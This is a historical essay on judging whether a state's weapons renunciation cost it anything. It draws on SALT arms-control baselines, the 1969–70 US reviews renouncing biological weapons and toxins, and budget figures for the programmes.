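# Evidence for judging whether a state's weapons renunciation cost it anything

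## What it means for a renunciation to cost something

A state renounces a weapon when it publicly commits, alone or by treaty, not to have, build or use it. States have renounced biological weapons, chemical weapons and some classes of nuclear missile. Some of these renunciations ended programmes that armed forces wanted and governments had already paid for. Others were costless restraint, meaning that the state did what it would have done anyway. A treaty's text rarely shows which kind it was, so historians turn to internal studies, budgets, lobbying by armed services, the dates on which programmes stopped, and later conduct. Such records are unusually open for the United States' 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. The same question now applies to pledges of restraint on artificial intelligence (AI), but most of the relevant records are still closed.

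Suppose two states sign a ban on the same weapon. One was about to deploy it and scraps it, while the other never meant to build it. Ten years later, inspectors find no banned weapons in either country. Both states have complied fully, but the ban had a large effect on the first state and none on the second.

### Compliance and depth

Political scientists argued over this problem in the 1990s. A group that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had found that states keep most of their agreements and that punishment plays little part in this. They concluded that future agreements could also work without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, arguing that states choose which treaties to write and often write ones that ask for little more than the signatories would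 do without a treaty.

Their illustration is a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that kept its funding. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces, Haydn instead of Mahler. Until she knows how hard the music was, she can learn very little about the cuts from her count.

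A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues modeled two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern holds for bargains of this type in general. If enforcement is weak and compliance is high, one likely reason is that states have mostly signed shallow agreements.

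### Three baselines

Measuring depth requires a baseline, an estimate of what the state would have done without the renunciation. Nobody can observe this directly. Downs and colleagues suggest two substitutes, both of which they call crude: the situation when the states signed, or the earlier trend continued. A third is the funded plan, meaning a programme for which the government had set aside money and a schedule. (A programme that a service has asked for without getting the money is only a requested plan, and makes a weaker baseline.)

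The situation at signing is the easiest of these to establish, but it leaves out whatever the state was about to build. It can also hide restraint that began during the negotiations. A trend accounts for growth already under way, but weapons programmes stop when a force reaches its intended size, and a projection from the busiest years will run well past that point. The funded plan comes closest to what a government intended, but it is often secret, and the government may have funded a programme as a bargaining chip.

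The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much the choice matters. Their first round ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The agreement, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation (2021), barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the limits at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could finish the silos it had begun, while the United States had none under construction.

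The answer is the same for the United States under all three baselines. It had 1,054 ICBMs at signing and, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, had not increased its missile deployments since 1967. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told a colleague in Washington that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". The message was secret, which usually makes such a statement more credible, but Kissinger was supplying arguments against Senator Henry Jackson, who had accused him of freezing the country into inferiority. He therefore had a motive to minimise what the United States had given up. The flat launcher count since 1967 is better evidence because it predates the quarrel.

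For the Soviet Union, the freeze removed nothing when measured from the situation at signing, but a lot when measured from the trend. Soviet ICBMs had risen from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, at some 200 a year, and five more years at that rate would have brought the total to about 2,500, roughly 900 above the limit.

Washington could only guess at Soviet plans, but there were signs that the missile buildup had already slowed. In December 1970, Sonnenfeldt reported to Kissinger that the Soviets had started ten groups of silos for their heaviest missile, the SS-9, in 1969 but only three in 1970, and that work on those three had stalled or slowed (*Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*). By October 1972, US intelligence analysts judged in the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* that the large ICBM deployment programmes of the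 1960s had "run their course" and that the Soviets were turning to better missiles and silos. If so, the freeze on missile numbers may have stopped very little.

| Baseline for ICBM launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Situation at signing | 1,054; the freeze removes none | 1,618, counting silos under construction; the freeze removes none |
| Earlier trend continued to 1977 | 1,054; the freeze removes none | About 2,500; the freeze removes about 900 |
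| Plan | No additional launchers planned; the freeze removes none | Unknown; perhaps few or none |

Sonnenfeldt's memorandum gives two reasons for caution about the bottom right-hand entry. First, analysts had seen Soviet construction starts peak once before and had confidently predicted that another missile, the SS-11, would level off at about 500, but there were about 850 by the end of 1970. Second, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs, had claimed that the SS-9 slowdown was a deliberate signal to the American negotiators. Sonnenfeldt found the signal "ragged" but would not dismiss it. If Arbatov was telling the truth, the talks had begun to restrain the Soviet programme well before anyone signed, and a baseline taken at signing misses that effect.

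### Growth under SALT II, and the cuts that followed

The second agreement, SALT II, at first appears to go deeper. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It set an equal limit on each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at 2,400 initially and 2,250 from 1985. Within that total, the framework in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* allowed 1,320 systems with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both observed its terms until 1986.

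SALT II required real reductions in launchers and bombers, as Downs and colleagues acknowledge. But it also let the number of ICBMs with MIRVs grow by 40 percent between signing and 1985, and they estimate that it allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They cite the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who noticed a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and the programmes that both sides had projected. Compared with those projections, the treaty required both sides to give up almost nothing.

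Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave senators a very different estimate, predicting that the Soviet Union might deploy 13,000 to 18,000 nuclear bombs by 1985 without SALT II and 9,500 with it, a reduction of 27 to 47 percent (Kaiser 1979, *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*). Brown was trying to win votes for the treaty, and his wide range shows how little he could know about what the Soviet Union would build without it. Goldblat's observation that the limits matched the plans is not decisive either, because they would match whether diplomats wrote the limits to fit the plans or planners, expecting a treaty, had already cut their programmes to fit it.

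The result also depends on what one counts. SALT I froze launchers but did not limit warheads, so measuring depth by silos alone would miss most of what the two countries were building. *Reflections the SALT Process*, an article in the CIA's files, includes testimony from William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces the growth of the Soviet arsenal to MIRVs, which SALT I did not constrain and SALT II constrained only moderately.

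Later agreements cut much further. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole category of missiles, a separate agreement reduced conventional forces in Europe, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. These look like clear cases of deep cooperation without strong enforcement, and Downs and colleagues admit they are inclined to count them as such. They hesitate because both possible baselines, the situation at signing and the earlier trend, came from a Soviet political system that no longer existed when they wrote. They remark that nobody would measure the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's behaviour inside it with its behaviour during the Second World War.

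The objection is a good one, but it does not apply equally to all three agreements. The Soviet Union signed the INF treaty four years before it dissolved, so the baseline is what Mikhail Gorbachev's government would have done without a treaty. That government still had the missiles and could have kept them. By the time of START, in 1991, economic collapse was forcing cuts regardless of the treaty. In both cases, the estimate has to be based on what the government that signed would have done, because using its predecessor's plans would attribute to the treaty the effects of a change in politics.

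### Four kinds of cost

Depth measures changed behaviour, but a renunciation can also cost a state something in other ways. It helps to record four costs separately.

The clearest sacrifice is a programme ended. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend one missile field and its capital. The United States had begun work at two missile fields, so it had to give one up. Only that field counts as a programme ended. The full American scheme, called Safeguard, envisaged 12 complexes, but the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the defence of the agreements, concede that Congress would not have paid for full Safeguard "under any circumstances".

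The loss of an option is harder to measure. The ABM Treaty gave each side the right to a second site that it did not much want. The National Security Archive records that the Soviets had no interest in defending a missile field, while Congress had little in defending Washington. When the two governments gave up those second sites in 1974, they lost nothing they were planning to build, but they did lose the freedom to change their minds. The value of that freedom depends largely on how long the ban lasts. In CVCE's *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger (21 June 1973)* (1973), Kissinger explained that the United States had accepted lower missile numbers for five years because it could not have caught up in that time anyway, and that the same numbers would mean something else in a permanent agreement. New American submarines were due at about the end of the five years, so a freeze that took nothing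 from the United States until 1977 could have cost it a lot soon afterwards.

Destroying existing weapons is the most visible form of renunciation, but the state may lose little by it. The loss is the value of the weapon's remaining useful life, minus the upkeep the state would have paid. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to increase its submarine missile tubes from 740 to 950 if it dismantled a corresponding number of older launchers. Those it could dismantle included launchers for its SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, which CIA analysts described as old and relatively vulnerable.

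Inspection can burden a state that gives up nothing else. For 15 years the United States and the Soviet Union had kept their underground nuclear tests below the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT with no formal policing. The two testing treaties they ratified in 1990 "merely codified existing limits", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991), but the new verification procedures were likely to cost each side millions of dollars. Such costs were large enough for Congress to want estimates in advance, and the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) provided them for five accords. SALT I had avoided most of this burden because each side relied on satellites and other means of watching from outside.

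None of these four includes the concessions a government makes at home to get a renunciation accepted. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who advise the president on behalf of the armed services, wanted new weapons programmes in return for supporting SALT I.

### Why a costless ban can be worth signing

A renunciation that costs a state nothing can still be valuable, because the same terms may bind another signatory. A government may sign for exactly that reason. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, calls this arms control for advantage, in which a state seeks stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or equal limits on a technology that favours the rival. Kissinger's office made this case for SALT I to Congress. Its briefing notes claimed that the agreement stopped at least part of the Soviet programmes while the American ones continued. Whether it did depends on what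 the Soviets would have built without the agreement, and American officials naturally preferred to assume that the existing trend would have continued.

The notes also contain a fallback argument that does not depend on the trend. Perhaps the Soviets had not intended to build more missiles, but now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement. Intentions change when leaders or threats change, and a signed ban makes it harder to act on new ones. The CIA's analysts described how this might work in Moscow. Brezhnev had staked his reputation on the accords. Ministries and military services had reached a consensus through long bargaining, and anyone who wanted to reverse it would have to bargain with all of them again. The analysts admitted that they had never had solid evidence about Soviet programme decisions, so this was an inference from how the system generally behaved.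 They also expected the Soviets to abandon the agreements if vital interests seemed to require it.

That last expectation is reasonable for any signatory. The ABM Treaty limited US missile defence for thirty years, through several changes of president and at least one serious shift in US thinking about missile defence, until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

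## Policy reviews: what officials said the weapon was worth

A policy review is an internal government study that sets out the options before a decision, with arguments for and against each. When a state has given up a weapon, the review is often the best record of what its officials thought they were losing. Counts of launchers and warheads don't show this, because governments keep many weapons that officials don't value much.

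Under President Nixon, reviews followed a regular procedure. Kissinger, his national security adviser, ordered each one with a numbered National Security Study Memorandum (NSSM). Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies wrote a report together, and a Review Group chaired by Kissinger went through the draft and sent it back for changes. The report then went to the National Security Council (NSC), where the president heard his senior advisers. The departments received his decision in a National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM). The system Nixon inherited left fewer written records. According to a paper in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume II*, senior officials met over lunch without a formal agenda, and the departments heard the results orally, with "frequent uncertainty about precisely what was decided".

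Most of the papers in a policy review are secret, which is the main reason to trust them more than a speech. A president announcing a renunciation wants credit for it at home and abroad. Officials writing a secret review are advising people who may have to fight without the weapon, and rival agencies read the drafts and object to what they think is wrong. The officials are still trying to persuade their readers, but those readers are fewer and harder to mislead than the audience for a speech.

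### The review of biological weapons

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for an immediate study of the chemical and biological programmes because he expected growing public criticism of them, according to Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in NSSM 59. He asked what threat other countries posed, how useful the weapons were and how the United States would use them. He also asked about testing, stockpiles and the aims of research, and whether the United States should ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war. These were open questions, and the review could have favoured keeping the weapons.

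The Pentagon had trouble agreeing on an answer. Two of its papers reached opposite conclusions about biological weapons, and Laird withdrew one of them. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he followed the work closely. In August he told the assistant secretary in charge of the Pentagon's contribution to include the views of all interested offices and to consult him as the papers took shape. In September Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who chaired the drafting group, wrote to Kissinger about the Pentagon's delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. By the end of that month Laird's office was recommending defensive research only, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep everything. A single Defense Department paper found in an archive may therefore not represent the department's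 view.

The president's science advisers had already finished their own study, which recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare, ending purchases of material for it and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, who headed the science office, sent these recommendations to Kissinger on 22 October and agreed with them.

Officials argued that the weapons had little military value because they were slow, unreliable and redundant. Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, made the first two points to the Review Group on 30 October. Biological agents need time to incubate, and nobody could predict how people would respond to them, so he thought commanders would rarely choose them. The National Security Council staff had pointed out that, to retaliate with them, the United States would have to notice that it was under biological attack, deliver a counterattack, and then wait for the enemy's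 population to fall ill. In an all-out war, both sides would be using nuclear weapons anyway, and disease would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought incapacitating agents, which make people ill but usually don't kill them, might help in a first strike on an unprepared enemy who could not escalate, but they saw no other use for them.

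Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs at the meeting, disagreed. According to the minutes, published as the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), he argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians and would give the president more choices. He warned that if a strict nuclear arms agreement came into force, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs in a war that was already nuclear. Vannoy said it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there could be kept out of Eastern Europe, Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

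Vannoy's best example of a use for the weapon was an island landing. The United States had an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days, lasting a week to ten days, so that troops could land while the defenders were too sick to fight. He acknowledged that some people would die, possibly children and the elderly. McRae answered that there was little data to show how well this would work, even on an island. Vannoy also conceded that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents, which suggests there had been little urgency to acquire them. Kissinger called the programme's low priority a form of tacit arms control.

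The majority judged that a state with a large nuclear arsenal did not need the weapons, but nobody at the meeting disputed that they would kill people. One participant mentioned American experiments indicating that they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building, and all agreed that a country could acquire them before it acquired nuclear weapons. A state without a large nuclear arsenal could therefore have considered the same evidence and decided to keep its programme.

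### The report of 10 November and the decision

After the meeting, the drafting group reworked its paper. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, dated 10 November, set out the biological choices and the main arguments as follows:

| Choice | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lethal weapons | Might deter others; too slow to rebuild in a crisis; a cheap hedge | Uncertain area of effect; not needed for deterrence; limits arms control options |
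| Keep incapacitating weapons | Useful before a landing or behind enemy lines; perhaps more humane; two to three years to restart production from scratch | Doubtful for deterrence or retaliation; most nations would think first use illegal; an enemy might not tell them from lethal ones |
| Offensive and defensive research only | Least risk of technological surprise; knowledge for protection; fairly quick response to new threats | Could look like preparation for war; weaker ability to respond in kind; fewer options |
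| Defensive research only | Some of the same knowledge; cheaper; could not look like preparation for war | Weakens offensive ability further; loss of facilities and expertise; more risk of surprise |

Two of the three objections to offensive research in the third row are that it falls short of keeping actual weapons, so they are arguments for a larger programme. The other objection is about appearances. The group said purely defensive research would be cheaper and look better, but admitted that it would yield less knowledge. It gave no military reason for stopping offensive research. The case against the weapons themselves was much stronger. If the United States gave up something in 1969 that its officials had good reason to want, it was most likely offensive research.

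Kissinger omitted the arguments for offensive research from the paper he sent Nixon with his recommendations on 17 November, the day before the council met. The other members had the full report, but if Nixon relied on Kissinger's paper, he would have missed the strongest arguments for the option he was about to reject.

The result was probably not in much doubt by then. A draft of the decision, filed under 17 November as *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), already states that the president has considered the report and reached his conclusions. Staffs write such drafts in advance, so this does not prove that Nixon had made up his mind. But according to the State Department's summary of the minutes, the council mostly discussed chemical weapons, which suggests that the biological question no longer needed much argument.

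On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating, and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He limited future work to defensive research, with an exception for whatever offensive study defence required. This exception affects how much the United States gave up, because Vannoy had told the Review Group that nobody could test defences without offensive weapons to test them against, and the final wording gave him part of what he wanted. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* assigned a committee of under secretaries to review the remaining work every year.

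The reviewers also underestimated one cost. In *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for the October meeting, Kissinger's staff reassured him that the country could quickly make weapons again if it kept a research base "and the existing production facility in readiness". By July 1970, however, Laird was planning to transfer the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to the health department, which would make it harder to resume production quickly. A review records what officials expected to lose when they made the decision, and the later loss can be larger.

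### Was the low valuation sincere?

If the reviewers' real motive was to quiet public criticism, they may have understated the value of biological weapons to make giving them up look sensible. The review's treatment of chemical weapons is evidence against this. Much of the domestic anger was about chemical weapons, after a series of accidents since early 1968 and a dispute over transporting and storing chemical agents. Officials who only wanted to appease critics would therefore have had strong reason to give up nerve gas first. Yet Laird's office, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department's representatives all favoured keeping a lethal chemical capability for retaliation, though they disagreed about its size. Nixon kept it and renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. (Wampler's introduction wrongly describes the decision as also ending the offensive chemical programme.)

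In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". He suggests that the claim that germ weapons had little military use was partly meant to mislead other states. The US government had a reason to do this, because the weapons were cheap and praising them would have promoted them to countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal.

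But the staff made the same judgement almost a month before the announcement, in a top secret summary that no foreign government was meant to see. They would have had little reason to mislead their own president in order to influence foreign readers. Tucker's point about technical success is harder to dismiss, and it fits the remarks at the Review Group about air-conditioned buildings. The two views are compatible, because the army may have finally built a weapon that worked when the rest of the government could see no use for it.

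### The toxin review of 1970

Nixon had not mentioned toxins in the November decision, which left their status unclear. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce. They cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, so they act like chemical weapons, but the United States made them by biological means. A newspaper soon reported that agencies disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff advised treating them as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness as chemical weapons. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, with a report due by 16 January.

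The toxin stocks were small. According to Guhin, they consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating agent called staphylococcal enterotoxin, and research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the enterotoxin deserved more research and development. But the army planned to mass-produce one of the toxins, while there were no such plans for most of the biological arsenal.

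The reviewers set out three options. Option I, which the Joint Chiefs wanted, kept open the right to develop and stockpile toxins, whether made by organisms or by chemical synthesis. Option II gave up toxins made by organisms but allowed synthetic ones. Option III gave up both and allowed only defensive research.

DuBridge backed Option II in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)* (1970). He argued that it would satisfy most critics, since the military would no longer need a biological production plant, while the Pentagon could still develop toxins once it learned to synthesise them. He thought Option III would restrict the Pentagon and do little more for public opinion. Laird's office seems to have leaned the same way. Its memorandum of 12 February, signed by Deputy Secretary David Packard, favoured research into synthesis, though Packard noted that the country could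 not yet make toxins this way.

Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Option III. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, he found the case for retaliating with toxins "not persuasive" when the United States already had lethal chemicals and was planning more. His other reasons were political. Keeping toxins would damage the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for a British draft treaty against biological weapons, and complicate ratification of the Geneva Protocol. It might also interest other countries in toxins.

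Nixon chose Option III, the most restrictive. The White House announced the decision on 14 February 1970, and a decision memorandum of 20 February recorded it for the departments.

The February decision on toxins clearly closed down less than the November decision. November ended a whole arsenal and most of the work behind it, in a programme costing some $36 million a year, while February removed a remnant. But the reviews also show how much support there was for keeping something, and by that measure the toxin decision looks like the larger sacrifice for its size. In October, only the Joint Chiefs had resisted a purely defensive programme. In February, DuBridge, who had wanted every offensive biological weapon gone, stopped short of giving up every toxin, and Laird's office apparently did too.

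What Nixon gave up depends on which rejected option his choice is compared with. Option II would have allowed toxins that nobody in the United States could yet synthesise, so in rejecting it he gave up a possibility. In rejecting Option I, he gave up the army's production plan, which would mean he ended a programme if the plan was already funded, or refused a request if it was not.

The two decisions also affected each other. Once Nixon had renounced biological weapons, the army would have had to keep a biological production plant open just for toxins, which would have cast doubt on his earlier promise. Keeping toxins would therefore have cost more money and done more reputational damage than it would have a year before. Most of Smith's case was about protecting the November announcement. The president gave up toxins in February partly to keep his first renunciation believable, so that choice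 alone doesn't show that he thought they were useless.

### Reading a declassified options paper

The people who draft policy options usually want one of them to win, and this affects how they present the choices. The NSC staff's October summary offered four options for biological weapons, but none really amounted to leaving the small existing stocks alone. The nearest was a "full capability", which the staff noted would require expanding current programmes. In the typed text of the same document, all other agencies agreed with Laird's office on defensive research, but someone added "except JCS" by hand. Kissinger's talking points, prepared before the meeting, included a reference to "general agreement" on that course, followed a few lines later by a warning that the Joint Chiefs might want to keep an offensive capability.

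The lists of pros and cons are negotiated texts as well. When Kissinger asked whether the paper stated the Joint Chiefs' views adequately, Vannoy replied that they had circulated changes to give it a better balance. A State Department official said that some of these changes would cause trouble for his department. DuBridge openly sent three changes along with his recommendation on toxins, to be made before the paper went to the president. One described toxins as chemical substances that differ from other chemicals only in being "produced primarily by biological organisms". This description is reasonable, but it is also the premise of the option he preferred.

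Footnotes in a policy review are useful because an agency that lost an argument may still have put its evidence there. The first objection to lethal weapons in the November report is that their area of effect is uncertain. The main list makes this technical question look settled, but according to a footnote, tests to date indicate that control is possible except in a strategic attack.

These papers also consider public relations, often in the same sentence as a military judgement. The NSC staff rejected full capability because "the political costs would be unacceptable" and there would be no military advantage to offset them. One way to assess such reasoning is to remove the political considerations and see how much remains. For lethal biological weapons, nearly all of it remains, since delay, unreliability and redundancy are military concerns. Less remains for offensive research, because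 the staff had only general doubts about whether the agents were useful. In Smith's memorandum on toxins, only a single sentence about retaliation remains. This test is rough, since a weapon that alienates allies may be a worse weapon for that reason, but it does separate claims that military experts could check from claims about public relations.

Officials' choice of words can also obscure what a state gave up. A footnote in the draft of 15 October, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), records that the Defense Department preferred the terms "biological agents" or "biological research agents", and the final report kept the note. Laird told his staff to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two separate programmes. He had a fair point, as the weapons differ a great deal. But in a December memorandum he listed "potential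 humanitarian dividends" from the new wording alongside deterrence and battlefield tactics. Calling one programme "warfare" and the other "research" makes the second sound as though it had never involved weapons.

The government released the November report with passages removed, first on 25 April 1996 in a 52-page version and again on 15 August 1997 in a 53-page version with different cuts. Wampler published both and advises comparing them, because one may include text missing from the other. The visible gaps are in the passages on foreign programmes, including the size of the Soviet chemical stockpile. The arguments about American biological weapons are intact, so historians can read in full what officials judged the weapons were worth, but not all the intelligence behind that judgement. In the minutes of the October meeting, the text after Kissinger's question about possible clandestine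 use by the Soviet Union is also missing.

Researchers can sometimes recover deleted passages from other copies of a document. The copy of Nixon's decision that a Senate committee obtained in the 1970s has different deletions from the one released later under the Freedom of Information Act, and an early draft contains more of the missing text. The draft shows that one passage removed from the later copy was an instruction to the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' biological weapons.

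## Budgets: what the money shows was planned

The officials who reviewed biological weapons in 1969 thought they had little military value. Budgets offer a check on that judgement. An official can call a weapon useless or vital without giving anything up, but money that a government spends on one weapon can't go to another. Budgets also cover many years, so historians can see whether a programme was growing or shrinking before the government renounced it, what the government had agreed to pay for later, and which activities lost their money. (American fiscal years then began on 1 July of the previous calendar year. Fiscal 1970 started almost five months before Nixon's announcement and ended seven months after it.)

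### A small and shrinking programme

Funding for the biological programme had been falling for years. According to the November 1969 report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, research funding peaked at $39 million in fiscal 1964, and the Pentagon had since cut it to about $30 million. In a history of its own work, written in 1977 and later released with deletions, the US Army (2009) described a similar decline in its funding, from $38 million in fiscal 1966 to $31 million in fiscal 1969.

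The Army's historians blamed the programme's reduced funding on the cost of the Vietnam War and the mounting efforts at the United Nations to reach a disarmament agreement. Both explanations suggest that a 1969 baseline is too low. Money that went to Vietnam might have come back after the war. And if the prospect of an agreement was already holding the programme back, some of the restraint came before the renunciation, as may have happened with the Soviet SS-9 missiles.

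By 1969 the United States had a very limited biological arsenal, with eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver biological agents. Engineers had finished a warhead for the Sergeant, a short-range missile, but the government had not put it into production. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, made up of $29.4 million for research, $5.5 million for running the production plant at Pine Bluff and $1.5 million for replacing decayed stocks. About half of the replacement money probably went on wheat rust, a crop disease, since the National Security Council staff put the cost of renewing 16 tons of it at $800,000 a year. These figures were not completely settled, as the October draft of *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* gave a total of $34.9 million, with no separate line for restocking.

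The United States was spending around $80 billion a year on defence at the time, and the biological programme took less than 0.05 per cent of that. It was small even compared with the chemical programme, for which the administration wanted $172 million in fiscal 1970. That sum included $57 million for tear gas and related weapons, mainly because of Vietnam, which was more than the planned budget for the entire biological programme.

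### Which lines disappeared

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) gives figures for the years that followed. The table below compares them with the November 1969 figures. The testing figures are the research total minus the other lines.

| Biological programme, $ million | November 1969 report | Fiscal 1970 | Fiscal 1971 | Fiscal 1972 (proposed) |
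|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive research | not listed separately | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| General investigations | not listed separately | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Defence against agents | not listed separately | 4.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Defensive equipment | not listed separately | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Testing | not listed separately | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| All research | 29.4 | 20.4 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| Replacing stocks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
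| Production plant | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36.4 | 24.9 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

Offensive research, restocking and the production plant had cost $8.0 million in fiscal 1970 and received nothing in fiscal 1971. Testing fell by half. But the total dropped by only $7.4 million because the government increased spending on defence against biological agents by more than half, so the net saving understates how much work ended.

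Spending on "general investigations" hardly changed, at about $6 million a year. It paid for studies of how an enemy might produce and spread biological agents, and of how agents behave in the air. The officials reported that all offensive work had stopped, but anyone who learns how an enemy could make and spread a disease also learns how to do it themselves. The name of the budget line therefore doesn't show how much offensive knowledge the United States gave up.

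The officials expected destroying the stocks to cost $11.5 million, which the Pentagon had budgeted in a separate account. At a saving of $7.4 million a year, the government would recover that money in about a year and a half.

### A cut of 52 percent or 30 percent

The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. A drop to $17.5 million is a 52 percent cut from $36.4 million, but a 30 percent cut from $24.9 million. The research figure in the November 1969 report came from the president's budget request for fiscal 1970, so the $36.4 million total is largely what the administration had asked for. The $24.9 million total is the funding the officials reported a year later. Research accounts for $9.0 million of the $11.5 million difference, and the production plant accounts for the other $2.5 million.

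Congress was responsible for some of the cuts. According to Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in 1969 to eliminate the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research. According to a footnote in the November report, House and Senate negotiators had agreed by 4 November on a smaller cut of $10.5 million to chemical and biological research. The act became law on 19 November, six days before Nixon's announcement. If biological research took a proportional share of the cut, it lost about $3.5 million.

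The renunciation probably explains some of the remainder, since more than half of fiscal 1970 came after it. For example, the plant cost $3.0 million instead of $5.5 million, which is roughly what it would have cost if the Pentagon had wound it down partway through the year.

The $11.5 million gap between the two totals is exactly the expected cost of destroying the stocks. The Pentagon may have moved the money from one account to the other, although nothing in either document connects the two sums. If the Pentagon did move it, the renunciation caused the whole gap, and 52 percent is the better figure.

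The chemical programme is a useful comparison because Nixon kept most of it. The administration had asked for $58 million for chemical research in fiscal 1970. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group later reported $31.6 million, or about $38 million including research on tear gas and herbicides, which it had begun to list separately. Funding for chemical research therefore fell by 35 to 46 percent, compared with 31 percent for biological research. Since funding for research on weapons the United States was keeping fell at least as fast, most of the early drop in biological research probably had causes other than the renunciation.

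Funding for the two programmes diverged only in the following year, when chemical research rose slightly, to $32.7 million, and biological research kept falling. The comparison is imperfect because the policy review had also put decisions on buying chemical weapons on hold, and Congress had restricted open-air tests of both kinds of weapon. On balance, though, it favours the smaller estimate.

Extending the earlier trend gives a similar result. If the Army's funding had kept falling at its 1966 to 1969 rate, it would have been about $22 million in fiscal 1973, but it was $11.8 million. The renunciation therefore seems to have reduced spending by about $7 million to $10 million a year, and the $19 million implied by the 1969 request is probably too high.

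### Requests that nobody funded

Using an administration's budget request as the baseline, as the 52 percent figure does, can exaggerate a sacrifice. A request from the armed services can exaggerate it far more.

In 1970 American troops were poorly protected against chemical and biological attack. They lacked automatic detectors and had too little protective clothing. The navy had designed a protective system for its ships in 1965 but had never had enough money to evaluate it fully. The Joint Chiefs proposed to fix these problems over eight years at a cost of $1.137 billion, or about $142 million a year. The Pentagon's five-year defence programme, which set out the forces and spending it had approved, did not provide for this.

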